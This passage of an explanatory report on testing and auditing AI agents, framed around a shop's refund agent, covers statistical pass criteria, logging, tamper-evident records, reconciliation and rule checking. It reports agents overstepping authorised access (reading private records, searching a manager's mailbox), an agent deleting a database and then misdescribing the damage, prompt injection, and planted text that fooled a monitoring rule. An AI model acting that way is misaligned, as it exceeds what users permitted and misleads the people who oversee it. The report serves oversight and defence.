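The organisation compares oversight rules on the development cases. One rule might send a case to a person whenever the agent's confidence is below 80 percent, another whenever it is below 90 percent. The organisation picks the rule that needs the least human review while still meeting the target, preferably with some margin, and then freezes it.

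Only then does anyone look at the results on the held-out cases. The software computes the combined success rate:

combined success = share accepted without review × success rate on those cases + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

It also computes a lower confidence bound, the counterpart of the upper bound above. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate is at least this high. The system passes only if the bound reaches the target. If it fails and the organisation changes the rule, the new rule must be tested on a fresh held-out set, because the old cases have become development cases.

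Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 16 agent systems and 750 clinical auditing cases, using half of the cases for development and holding out the other half. In one case, the agent must determine whether a patient in intensive care developed an acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. For each case, the agent searches the patient's record, applies the medical standard, and returns one of four verdicts with a confidence figure.

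GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly equal accuracy on the development cases, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. But to pass at a target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2 percent of the held-out cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6 percent. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its errors, so its review rule sent more of them to reviewers. It was right on about 84 percent of the cases accepted without review. With reviewers who are right 90 percent of the time, the combined accuracy is 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86 percent, with a lower bound of 82.6 percent.

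GLM-5.2 needed the least review of all, 10.9 percent, and its estimated success rate of 76.2 percent was above the target. It still failed because the lower bound of that estimate, 72.5 percent, was below the target. A safety margin matters because rules tend to perform better on the cases used to tune them than on new ones. When Chatrath and colleagues chose rules that only just met the target on the development cases, 46 percent of the rules passed on the held-out cases. With a margin of five percentage points, 95 percent passed.

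Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers are right 90 percent of the time but didn't measure it, which is a large weakness of the study. When they lowered the figure to 80 percent, the average share of cases needing review, across all systems and a range of targets, rose from 53 to 76 percent. The shop would do better to measure its own reviewers by mixing refund requests with known answers into their normal work. If they are right 90 percent of the time, sending them more cases can't bring the system up to a 95 percent target.

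Suppose the shop does set a 95 percent target and tests the system on 200 held-out refund requests. The agent and the reviewers handle 193 correctly, or 96.5 percent. The system still fails, because the lower bound on its true success rate is 93.5 percent, which is below the target. A system with that true rate would get 193 or more right one time in 20. To pass with 200 cases, the shop's system would need at least 196 correct.

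Even a good system, with a true success rate of 96.5 percent, would pass a 200-case test only about one time in six. Failing doesn't prove that the system is below the target, and READY allows for a verdict of insufficient evidence. The remedy is to test the system on a larger set of new cases. Roughly 600 would be enough for it to pass if 96.5 percent of its answers were again correct.

### Why repeats of one task are not new cases

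Running 30 realistic refund cases ten times each takes less work than writing 300 cases with known answers, but it usually provides less evidence. The calculation above assumed 300 independent runs, and repeated runs of the same case may not be independent. The more consistently an agent behaves on the same task, the less each repeat adds.

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much test runs before launch can show. Authorization drift occurs when an agent, with no attacker involved, oversteps what its task authorises because the extra access seems useful. Configuration drift, by contrast, is a change in the settings. In the paper's opening example, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it also reads private customer history and searches a manager's mailbox.

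The study contains 648 tasks, each with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that is not permitted. Cao and colleagues ran 13 models on them and collected 25,207 trajectories, including some from runs with additional agent software. A program compared each tool call with a list of calls forbidden for that task, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed the work.

The more capable models overstepped in 43 to 61 percent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, completed the task in 92.3 percent of runs and overstepped in 57.1 percent. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in only 2.9 percent, but it completed 26.9 percent of its tasks. An agent that does little breaks few rules. The shop's agent, for example, could get through 300 runs without a wrongful refund by never issuing refunds, so a test should count a run as clean only if the agent also did the job.

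Cao and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test, so these rates should not be expected in ordinary use. They had two models try each draft task four times, and the automatic check accepted a task only if at least two of the eight runs overstepped. Tasks that kept failing the check went to a person. One of the two screening models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of all, 60.5 percent, and the screening may be part of the reason. A human check of 20 tasks found that 6 lacked a properly workable permitted path. For 86 percent of the tasks, though, at least one run finished without overstepping, so most tasks did not force the agent to overstep.

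For the shop, how consistently a task leads to overstepping matters more than the overall rate. Cao and colleagues ran each task four times per model. For the three models that overstepped most, a task that led to overstepping at least once did so in about 83 to 86 percent of its runs. The pattern is clearest for Sonnet 4.6, which overstepped at least once on 66 percent of the tasks and never on the rest. If its overall rate of 57.1 percent had applied independently to every run, it would have overstepped at least once on about 97 percent of them. Most of the variation was therefore between tasks rather than between runs of the same task.

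If the shop's agent is similarly consistent, ten runs of one refund story carry little more information than one. In the extreme case, where all ten always come out the same way, 300 clean runs of 30 stories count as only 30 runs. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 9.5 percent instead of 0.99 percent, or about 950 failures in 10,000 tasks instead of 99. The correct bound is somewhere between the two, but counting stories is safer. READY likewise keeps repeated runs of a case together, and it groups cases from the same customer or site if they are likely to resemble one another.

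Running each task several times still helps find the tasks on which an agent can go wrong. Mistral Small 3.1 overstepped in 25 percent of runs but at least once on 40 percent of tasks, so a single attempt at each task would have missed many of those 40 percent.

Developers' published results are often hard to interpret for the same reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines cases where developers reported no or almost no failures. One OpenAI result comes from repeated attempts at a single task. An Anthropic result counts tasks that each allow 30 attempts, and in a Gemini report the number of attempts varies from 5 to 30. None of these counts can be used directly in a formula that assumes independent runs. A reported "0 percent" can't support a bound on the failure rate without the number of runs, and it may be a small number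 rounded down.

### Conditions that the tests leave out

Every bound so far applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose that 2 percent of the shop's customers pay partly with gift cards, that the agent always gets these refunds wrong, and that the test contains no gift cards. The agent passes all 300 test runs and then makes about 200 mistakes in 10,000 tasks, twice what the bound allows. The fault lies in how the test cases were chosen, not in the formula. A random sample of 300 would have contained about six gift-card orders, and the chance of drawing none is about one in 400. Somebody must have written the test cases from memory, or drawn them from a period before the shop sold gift cards.

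Random sampling from past requests prevents the first of these errors but not the second. Last year's customers were writing to human staff, and some people will behave differently once they know that software decides on refunds. A fraudster who finds wording that works will reuse it and tell others, so such requests can grow from almost none to a substantial share within days. Longer tasks can also bring out new behaviour, as OpenAI found with a long-running model whose failures its earlier tests had missed.

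*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops statistical certificates for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, says the main risk is that people will misuse these certificates as unconditional safety claims. The certificates hold only under assumptions that audits do not test. Chatrath and colleagues similarly limit a READY result to the kinds of cases and the exact configuration that the organisation tested. If the organisation changes the model or the tools, it has to run the agent again. If it only raises its target, it can recompute the result from the existing records.

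Testers of conventional programs can measure coverage as the share of the code that their tests have executed. This is a poor measure for an agent, because the same few lines of code pass on every call to the refund tool, sensible or not. Huo and colleagues found no accepted standard for agents. They list what practitioners use instead: unusual cases that experts think of, samples of trajectories, groups of similar user requests, and failure rates that the project team considers tolerable. They suggest that a proper measure would cover patterns of tool use, kinds of input, states of memory and effects on outside systems, and allow for an agent behaving differently on each run. Nobody has yet turned this into a number that two organisations could compare.

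A shop testing an agent can attach a table to its test results. For each rule in the approved policy, the table gives the number of distinct cases in which the agent could have broken the rule and the number in which it did. The shop can add rows for conditions such as an outage of the payment service, a customer who lies about an order, or a conversation that goes on for 50 messages. A zero in the first column means the tests provide no evidence about that rule or condition, no matter how many runs the agent completed without a violation. The person who signs the approval then has to use their own judgment, rather than a statistical formula, to decide whether to launch with that gap.

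## Which records can prove what an agent did?

Once the agent is in use, the shop's reviewers no longer choose what it does and have to find out from records. Suppose a customer writes that a $350 espresso machine arrived broken, the head of customer service approves a refund, and the agent issues it. A reviewer who wants to establish what happened a month later can check four kinds of record, which differ in who writes them and what they leave out.

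### Four records of one refund

The agent's own account is the weakest evidence of what it did. This account might be a message telling the customer that the money is on its way, or an answer to a later question about its actions. The model produces this text like any other, so the text can describe a payment that never happened. After an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a user's database in 2025, its account of the damage was wrong. A message to the customer does prove what the agent told them, which matters if they later hold the shop to it.

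The trajectory is better because the agent's software writes it during the run, so it shows which calls the model made and in what order. But it also includes the agent's own account, such as any reasoning the model wrote out, which may be false even if it was recorded accurately. And if the payment service pays a refund but its reply gets lost, the trajectory will show a failed call even though the customer has the money.

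Another record comes from the gate, the point where a program allows or blocks an action. For the shop's refunds, this is the refund tool. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes an open-source governance layer whose gate logs a verdict on each action: allow, block, redact, throttle or flag for review. Quadri argues that ordinary monitoring tools record how long an agent took, how much it used and what path it followed, but not whether anyone had authorised the action. Quadri developed the product meant to fill this gap, but the distinction is real, because a trajectory with a refund call and a successful reply doesn't show which rule let the call through.

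The payment service's own log, a system-side record, is the best evidence that money moved. For similar reasons, some agent benchmarks check the state the agent left the system in as well as its final answer. Huo and colleagues name τ-bench and OSWorld as examples. But the payment service has no record of why the customer wanted a refund, or of a $900 refund call that the refund tool rejected. Each agent should also have its own payment key, because the log can't show which agent used a shared one.

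| Record | Who writes it | What it can omit | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | The model | Anything | What the agent told people |
| Trajectory | The agent's software | Actions outside the logged tools, and effects after a lost reply | Which calls the model made and what came back to it |
| Decision log | The gate | Actions that bypass the gate, and whether an allowed action succeeded | Which rule allowed or blocked a call |
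| System-side record | The payment service, database or mail server | The reason for an action, and calls that the gate blocked | That money moved, data changed or an email left, and under which key |

Two records are worth more than one only if a single fault can't corrupt both. The shop's refund tool is part of the agent's software, so one bug could corrupt both the trajectory and the decision log. *aiAuthZ* (2026) proposes moving the gate and its log off the agent's machine, so that the agent's software holds neither the keys nor the policy.

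### What one log entry should contain

A reviewer should be able to reconstruct a single action without asking the people who built the agent. For the espresso machine, a complete entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | The gate's clock |
| Call number | c-212 | The agent's software |
| Agent identity | refund-agent-01 | The credential that the gate checked |
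| Acted for | Customer 4471, signed in, chat 20931 | The chat system |
| Configuration version | Baseline 7, with its fingerprint | The program that started the agent |
| Tool and arguments | Issue a refund: order 58213, 350.00 dollars, "arrived broken" | The tool call |
| Policy decision | Allowed under rule 2: totals above 200 dollars need an approval | The gate |
| Approval reference | A-619: head of customer service, 14:29:51, order 58213, 350.00 dollars | The approval system |
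| Result | Paid, refund number r-880 | The payment service's reply |
| Change of state | Total refunded on order 58213 rose from 0 to 350.00 dollars | A new query to the payment service |

Developers tend to log the tool, its arguments and the result because they need them to fix bugs, but the other fields matter more to a reviewer. Without the configuration version, nobody can tell whether a violation happened under the approved baseline or after someone changed it. An approval reference is useful only if it includes the order and the amount, since otherwise one approval could cover any number of refunds. The change of state would expose the two $150 refunds on one order, because the second entry would show the total refunded rising from $150 to $300.

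The gate should log its decision before it sends the request and log the result when the reply arrives, both under the same call number. If the software crashes in between, the log will contain a decision without a result, and a reviewer will know to check the payment service's log. If the gate wrote the whole entry at the end, the same crash would leave no record of a refund that may well have gone through.

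The log also needs to record blocked calls. A series of rejected 900-dollar refunds costs the shop nothing, but it may mean that a fraudster has found a way to persuade the agent to attempt them.

### Matching the log against the payments

A log can be missing entries even if every entry it contains is accurate. Accountants check for missing entries by reconciliation, in which they match two lists of the same events from independent sources, item by item and in both directions. The shop can match its logged refund calls against the payment service's list of refunds in the same way. It should get that list from the payment service without going through the agent's software, and the list should include refunds made under every key and staff account.

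Matching is easiest if the refund tool sends the call number to the payment service and the service stores it with the refund. Otherwise reviewers have to match by order, amount and time, which is unreliable when an order has several similar refunds.

Suppose the gate allowed 40 refund calls on one day, and the payment service lists 40 refunds for the same day. Matching them by call number produces only 38 pairs, leaving two calls without a refund and two refunds without a call. A reviewer who compares only the totals would miss these mismatches.

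| Orphan | What the reviewer finds | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Call c-231, 85 dollars | The payment service was down and the request timed out | The customer is still waiting for the money |
| Call c-248, 60 dollars, at 23:58 | The refund is on the next day's list, at 00:01 | No fault, only the cut-off at midnight |
| Refund r-903, 45 dollars | A staff account made it | An employee paid it by hand |
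| Refund r-917, 310 dollars | The agent's payment key made it | Money left under the agent's authority with no logged call |

A logged call without a refund usually means that something failed along the way. The payment service may have refused the request, or the software may have logged a call it never sent. The damage tends to be small, though the agent may have told the customer that the refund was complete.

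A refund without a logged call is more worrying, and the reviewer should first check which key was used to make it. Refund r-917 could have come through another tool that can reach the payment key, or from a thief who copied the key. The refund tool may also have made an ordinary call whose log entry was lost. In each case the log is incomplete, and until the shop knows why, it can't treat the other entries as a full account of what the agent did.

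The 38 pairs of calls and refunds also need to be checked. A call for 35 dollars paired with a refund of 350 dollars is not a match. If two refunds have the same call number, the software probably repeated a request that had already succeeded and paid the customer twice.

Reconciliation works less well for actions that change nothing. If the agent looks up a customer without a reason, no balance changes and no email is sent. The only independent evidence is the database's log of who read what. Many organisations never turn this log on, or turn it off because it grows quickly. The shop should decide before launch whether to keep it, since it can't recreate the entries later.

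The same method works for whole runs. Reviewers can easily look for a gap like the one in Anthropic's July search by comparing the list of transcripts searched with the list of all runs that a test system started.

### Showing that nobody changed the log afterwards

Whoever misuses an agent, or is responsible for a mistake, may want to edit the log. An append-only log makes this harder by accepting new entries and refusing changes to old ones. A hash chain makes edits visible by linking each entry to the one before it. In the version that *aiAuthZ* describes, each entry has a running number *n* and a fingerprint *h*, which a program computes with a standard function called SHA-256:

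*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, content of entry *n*)

If someone changes the amount in entry 212 from 350 to 150 dollars, a program that recomputes the fingerprints from the start will find that the one stored with entry 212 no longer matches. If the forger replaces that fingerprint too, the one stored with entry 213 no longer matches, because it depends on the old one. The program reports the first break and whether it is a missing entry number, a wrong link to the previous entry or altered content.

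A forger with full access to the log can still recompute every fingerprint from entry 212 onwards, and the result will pass the check. Deleting the newest entries is even easier, because the shorter chain is still valid. To guard against both, the shop can regularly copy the latest fingerprint somewhere the forger can't alter it, such as storage that blocks changes or a public log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses a blockchain. If the shop copies the fingerprint once a day, a forger can rewrite only the entries added since the last copy without being caught this way.

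Quadri instead uses a keyed chain, building on a design that Schneier and Kelsey published in 1998. Only someone with a secret key can compute a valid fingerprint, so nobody can forge the log with access to the log alone. But the same key is used to write and check the chain, so anyone who can verify it can also forge it. Quadri assumes that the operator who holds the key is trustworthy, but also lists a compromised operator among the threats that the chain should detect. The chain protects against such an operator only if somebody else holds the key. Quadri acknowledges that only operators can verify the evidence in the current version, so an outside auditor would have to trust the operator.

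None of these techniques helps with an event that was never logged. If refund r-917 left no entry, the remaining entries will still verify, with or without a blockchain. A hash chain also preserves false entries along with true ones. The shop would probably gain more from daily reconciliation than from a hash chain, because lost entries and forgotten tools are likely to be more common than forgery.

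The agent should not be able to alter its own log. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards institute, has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with and named the integrity of audit trails as a gap. In the shop's pre-launch review, the reviewer therefore also tries to change and delete a log entry with each of the agent's credentials, and every attempt should fail.

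### Common formats and what they leave out

If every product names its fields differently, reviewers have to write new matching rules for each agent. Huo and colleagues describe raw agent logs as unstructured text without a standard format. The most developed attempt at a standard comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for monitoring software. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names the fields of a span, the record of one operation such as a model call or a tool call.

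For a tool call, the conventions recommend recording the tool's name and the call number. The arguments and the result are optional, and software that follows the conventions should leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless someone opts in. The project sensibly explains that this content is large, often sensitive and sometimes regulated. But under these defaults, a refund the model issues through the order-reading tool looks the same in the records as an order lookup, so the shop has to turn on recording of the arguments.

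Records can also be missing because monitoring systems often keep only a sample of spans to save money. A sample is enough for measuring speed but useless for reconciliation. Developers also have to add spans by hand for any tool that the automatic software doesn't cover, and if they forget one, its use isn't recorded.

The conventions' separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that answered are particularly useful to a reviewer. If the two names differ, the provider may have switched to another release, but this check works only if the provider reports the name correctly.

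The conventions were written for developers, which explains what they leave out. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, a commentary from the software company TinyFish, points out that they identify the agent's name and version but not who authorised it to act or under what constraints. The tool-call fields in the version described above also have no place for a policy decision, an approval reference or a change of state. The shop can add its own fields, but another company's review software won't recognise them.

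The format is also still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new name for the field that holds the model's provider. A search for the old name would silently miss every later entry, so each entry should include the version of the format. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they had the status "Development" and no official release.

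### Privacy, retention and the EU's logging rules

A complete trace of the shop's agent contains customers' names, addresses, complaints and whatever else they typed into the chat. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that such a log becomes a valuable target. Huo and colleagues note that a long trajectory can exceed 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), most of them irrelevant to any given failure.

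It helps to store the two kinds of content separately. For production systems with sensitive or bulky content, OpenTelemetry recommends putting the messages in separate storage and keeping only a reference in the span, so that different people can have access to each. The shop could then keep the structured entries for years and delete the chat messages sooner. It could still prove that it paid 350 dollars with approval, but nobody could establish what the customer wrote once the messages were deleted.

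*aiAuthZ* describes a way to erase personal data from a log whose entries can't be deleted. The program computes each entry's fingerprint from the decision and a digest of the content, which is itself a fingerprint, and stores the encrypted content beside the entry. When the retention period ends, it erases the encrypted content, keeps the entry and logs the erasure, and the chain still verifies. If the digest is an ordinary one, someone could recover an erased phone number, for example, by computing the digests of all plausible numbers and seeing which one matches. Mixing a secret value into each digest, and erasing that value together with the content, would prevent this.

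Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different period. Authorities can also demand access to a provider's logs with a reasoned request.

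The European Union postponed these duties in a regulation of 8 July 2026, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows no change to the wording of the three articles.

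Systems already in use before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. It is unclear from the provision whether a new prompt or a newer model counts as a significant change, and agents often get both.

An agent that refunds kettles is probably not high-risk, so the shop would have no duty under these articles. Even if they applied, they would require little. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. For other systems, none of the three articles mentions tool arguments, approval references, protection against tampering or reconciliation.

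Keeping transcripts for six months may also be too short. Anthropic found the fourth incident in its cybersecurity tests more than six months after it happened, and would probably never have found it if it had already deleted the transcripts.

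## How are logged actions checked against the approved policy?

Reviewers use conformance checking to find out whether the policy allowed what the agent did. They test the events in a complete log against rules about which sequences of events are allowed. The method comes from process mining, in which analysts compare a company's event logs with the workflow its staff should follow.

A program can do much of this checking, but only after someone has made the policy precise. The shop's policy requires an approval for refunds above 200 dollars. To turn that rule into a test, a programmer has to know whether the approval must name the order and the amount, and how long it stays valid. These are policy decisions, so the person who signed the policy should make them. Suppose they decide that an approval covers one order and one amount, and expires after 24 hours.

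### Four kinds of rule

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, sort rules by what a checker has to look at. The shop's policy could contain one of each kind:

| Kind of rule | Example for the refund agent | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | The agent sends no email to an address outside the company | The arguments of the call |
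| Earlier events | The agent refunds an order only after looking it up in the same chat | Everything logged in the chat before the refund |
| Time limit | Every refund above 200 dollars follows an approval for the same order and amount within the past 24 hours | Earlier events with reliable times |
| Meaning of text | The agent never promises a refund that nobody has approved | The messages, and a person or language model to interpret them |

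The first three kinds are structural, so a program can check them using the fields of the log. For the last kind, the program would have to recognise that "you'll have your money by Friday" is a promise.

### One rule, checked by hand

Programmers can write structural rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In the version that Kekatos and colleagues use, the approval rule looks like this:

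□ ∀*o*, *a*: (refund(*o*, *a*) ∧ *a* > 200) → ◆[0, 24 h] approval(*o*, *a*)

The square means "at every point in the log", and ∀ means "for every order *o* and amount *a*". The part in brackets picks out refunds above 200 dollars. The arrow means "requires", and the diamond means "at some point within the past 24 hours". In words, whenever the agent refunds more than 200 dollars on an order, somebody must have approved that amount for that order in the previous 24 hours.

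Here is a short log to run it on:

| Time | Event | Order | Amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Approval | 58301 | $350 | |
| Monday 09:20 | Refund | 58301 | $350 | Pass, approved 20 minutes earlier |
| Monday 10:00 | Approval | 58317 | $420 | |
| Monday 15:00 | Refund | 58322 | $180 | The rule does not apply |
| Tuesday 09:50 | Refund | 58317 | $420 | Pass, approved 23 hours and 50 minutes earlier |
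| Tuesday 11:00 | Approval | 58340 | $260 | |
| Tuesday 11:05 | Refund | 58340 | $290 | Violation, nobody approved $290 |

For each refund above 200 dollars, the checker looks back 24 hours for an approval with the same order number and amount. The refund on order 58317 narrowly passes, since the same call at 10:01 would have been a violation. If the log recorded only the hour, the checker could miss a late refund, because an approval at 10:05 and a refund at 10:55 the next day would look exactly 24 hours apart.

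The last refund is the violation. A looser rule that required only some approval on the order would have let it through.

Even the stricter formula lets one approval cover more than one refund. If the agent had paid the 420 dollars a second time at 09:55 on Tuesday, the checker would have found the same approval and passed that refund too. To prevent this, the shop has to add that no other refund on the order may come between the approval and the refund being checked. Mistakes like this are easy to make and hard to see in the formula, so it's worth testing every new rule on a small log with known answers before relying on it.

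### How a sequence can break a policy although each step passes

An agent's permissions usually depend on its identity and the type of action. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that this is not enough, because many of the violations that organisations care about depend on the whole sequence of actions. For example, an agent may have permission to read a confidential database and to send external email. If it reads the database and then sends an email, it may have leaked the data, but nobody could tell from either step alone.

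The shop's agent could similarly break the privacy rule through two actions that are each allowed on their own. It could look up customer B's order and then answer customer A in the chat with a message that contains B's address.

Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of four things: the agent, its path so far, the action it proposes next, and a record shared across all agents. The shared record is included to catch violations that no single path contains. In their example, a bank has an information barrier between its advisory and trading sides. An advisory agent that has read about a pending deal passes a task to a trading agent, and information crosses the barrier although each agent stayed within its own permissions.

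Limits on totals cause the same problem, as with the two 150-dollar refunds on one order. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that makes three 90-dollar purchases, each under its 100-dollar limit, which together exceed its daily limit of 250 dollars. In another of the paper's examples, an insurer's rule sends any customer with more than 250,000 dollars of past losses to a manager. The customer passes the check when the file shows 210,000 dollars, but the check isn't run again after a later document adds 75,000 dollars.

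To fix these faults, the purchasing agent needs a running total, which no step currently keeps, and the insurer needs to apply its already correct rule again to the final figure. Both repairs depend on grouping the right entries. If the shop's agent pays the two 150-dollar refunds in separate chats, a checker that reads one chat at a time will miss the violation, so it has to group refunds by order. For a limit per customer, it would have to group them by customer, and it would miss someone who splits refunds between two accounts.

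Neither paper measures how often such violations happen, and both have authors at companies with a stake in how common they are. But anyone can verify the arithmetic, which shows that no improvement to a check that looks at one step at a time would help catch these violations.

Kaptein and colleagues prefer to check each action before it runs, since checking the log can only detect violations that have already happened. Checking the log is the only option for an organisation that rents an agent from a provider and receives its logs but cannot intercept its calls. It is also an easy way to try out a rule. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running each new rule in a mode that only records its verdicts, then reviewing those verdicts on a representative sample of runs before using the rule to block anything.

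### What structural rules caught in recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues tested structural rules on runs that other researchers had recorded. They wrote five general rules, each requiring an approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. A program sorted every recorded tool call into these kinds by words in the tool's name. MonPoly, an existing program for checking temporal rules, then checked the sorted calls against the five rules.

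| Recorded runs | Harmful runs that the rules flagged | Harmless runs that the rules flagged |
|---|---|---|
| STAC: chains of innocent-looking calls with a harmful last step | 71.8% of 483 | None in the collection |
| AgentDojo: attackers plant instructions in what the agent reads | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 |
| R-Judge: agent records labelled safe or unsafe | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

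The main problem is false alarms. In the banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4 percent of successful attacks but also 79.2 percent of harmless runs. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help people choose runs to review but shouldn't block actions by themselves. They trace the false alarms to the recordings. In AgentDojo, the user writes one message and the agent then works alone, so nobody can approve anything, and a rule that looks for payments without approval flags every payment.

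A more specific rule did better by flagging a transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in the account data the agent had read earlier. Compared with the general rule on payments, it lowered false alarms in banking from 44 to 24 percent, but detection also fell, from 79.2 to 70 percent. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell when the researchers pooled 700 harmless runs by many models.

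The rule had a weakness that matters for any check based on earlier events. An attacker could make a stranger look like a known recipient by planting one line formatted as an account entry, and this reversed the verdict in 94 percent of the flagged banking runs. The researchers changed the rule to accept only values returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. The planted line no longer worked, and the rule caught as many attacks as before. Likewise, an order number that a customer pastes into the shop's chat should not count as a lookup.

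Sorting calls by tool name also caused errors. The program treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an approval, because "ack" is short for "acknowledge". The name of the messaging service "Slack" also contains those letters, so the program counted 595 calls that invited or removed Slack users as approvals. Each one suppressed all later alarms in its run. This kind of error is easy to miss because the checker keeps running and finds fewer violations, which can be mistaken for better compliance. The shop can guard against this by adding a few invented violations to a copy of its log and seeing whether the checker finds them.

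None of the study's three collections contains timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues wrote their own logs to test rules with time limits. One of these rules set a 24-hour limit on consent, much like the shop's approval rule. MonPoly passed an export 12 hours after consent and flagged one after 48 hours. These results show that the software handles time correctly, but they don't measure how often real agents act on expired approvals.

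The shop's logs contain approvals, amounts and times, so they should suit such rules better than these collections do. τ-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service conversations, provides some support for this. Its rules require the agent to ask before it changes anything, and the user gave explicit permission before a change in 52.5 percent of the runs. In the STAC chains, the user gave such permission before the harmful step in only 0.6 percent of cases. But τ-bench has no attack labels, so the researchers could not measure detection on it.

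### Scoring a whole procedure

Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, use temporal rules to measure how closely an agent follows a prescribed procedure. Each rule has a weight, and the score is the share of the weight that the agent satisfied:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the broken rules ÷ weight of all rules)

The rules fall into six layers: choosing the right branch, copying values correctly from the request, the overall order of calls, the order within pairs of calls, the number of calls, and the exact values computed along the way. The tests covered seven models on 12 patterns of work, such as loops and branches, using artificial arithmetic tools with known correct results.

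Overall order was the weakest layer for every model, with pass rates from 11 to 69 percent. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got the right final answer in 94.4 percent of runs but passed only 15.3 percent of the checks on overall order. Anyone who looked only at its answers would have thought it was following the procedure. Some of these failures may be harmless, since models often made calls simultaneously when the procedure required them one after another. Before writing an order rule, the shop should ask whether the order matters. It does for an approval and a refund, but probably not for two lookups.

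Some rules can only be checked after the agent's run ends. If every refund must eventually lead to a message to the customer, a checker cannot report a violation while the agent is still working, because the message may still come. Elkoussy and Perez therefore leave such rules until the run is over.

The score is better suited to training and comparing models than to a review, where the reviewers need the list of broken rules. If the approval rule carries 5 percent of the weight, an agent that pays 900 dollars without approval but does everything else right scores 0.95.

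### What structural rules could not judge

Both studies were limited by checking the form of actions but not their meaning. About 29 percent of the STAC cases involve harmful text or misplaced trust in a tool's result, and the five rules could catch these only by detecting the act of sending. The limitation is greater for R-Judge because most of its unsafe records involve problems such as leaked private details or bad advice, which can't be detected from the order of the calls.

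Elkoussy and Perez tried to check the meaning of answers indirectly. In a test with questions about program code, they required every file name, identifier and number in an answer to appear somewhere in what the tools had returned. An answer can pass this rule and still be wrong, since a number can appear in a tool's result without being the right number for the question. A refusal passes automatically because it contains nothing to check, and refusals accounted for most of the improvement after the researchers told models to answer only from evidence. A language model asked whether the tools' results supported each answer accepted 6.4 percent of the answers, while the rule accepted 20.9 percent.

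The study's six layers don't cover timing, privacy or coordination between agents. Someone who knows the work also has to write the rules, and the study doesn't measure how long this takes or how often people get them wrong.

### Using a language model as the reviewer

For rules that need judgement, an organisation can give a language model the policy and the trajectory and ask whether the trajectory complies. The model can be wrong, as the judge often was in the tests of the flight-booking agent. Fixed rules can replace it, but Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that these may miss violations that depend on meaning.

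Checking also takes a lot of computation, because trajectories are long and the model has to reread every stored one whenever the organisation writes a new rule. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) suggest reading each trajectory only once in *Write Once, Check Many*. A model called the writer turns the trajectory into a ledger, a factual account of the agent's actions with their recipients, amounts, files and outcomes. The writer never sees a policy and has instructions not to judge anything. Later, a second model, the reader, gets the ledger and one policy, but not the original trajectory. It returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

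The researchers tested the ledger on 900 trajectories and eight sets of policies, using the same 12-billion-parameter model to write and read it. They compared this with having the same model reread the full trajectory each time. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen violation gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen compliant run, where 0.5 is guessing. The ledger was more accurate on four sets. They detected no difference on the other four, which doesn't prove there is none.

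The ledger was clearly better than rereading the trajectories for policies that combine several facts. On one set of such policies, from tasks that tempt an agent into hidden sabotage, the ledger's AUC was 0.777, compared with 0.706 for rereading and 0.713 for rereading with a model more than twice as large. Most of this gain came from a single policy, which forbade emails to anyone the user had not mentioned. Recipients are probably easier to check in a short account that keeps each email together with its recipient than in 30,000 tokens of raw output. When the rereading model first had to list the relevant actions, its disadvantage largely disappeared, but it had to repeat that work for every policy.

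| Policies checked separately | Tokens with a ledger, including writing it | Tokens with rereading |
|---|---|---|
| One, sabotage tasks | 34,000 | 30,100 |
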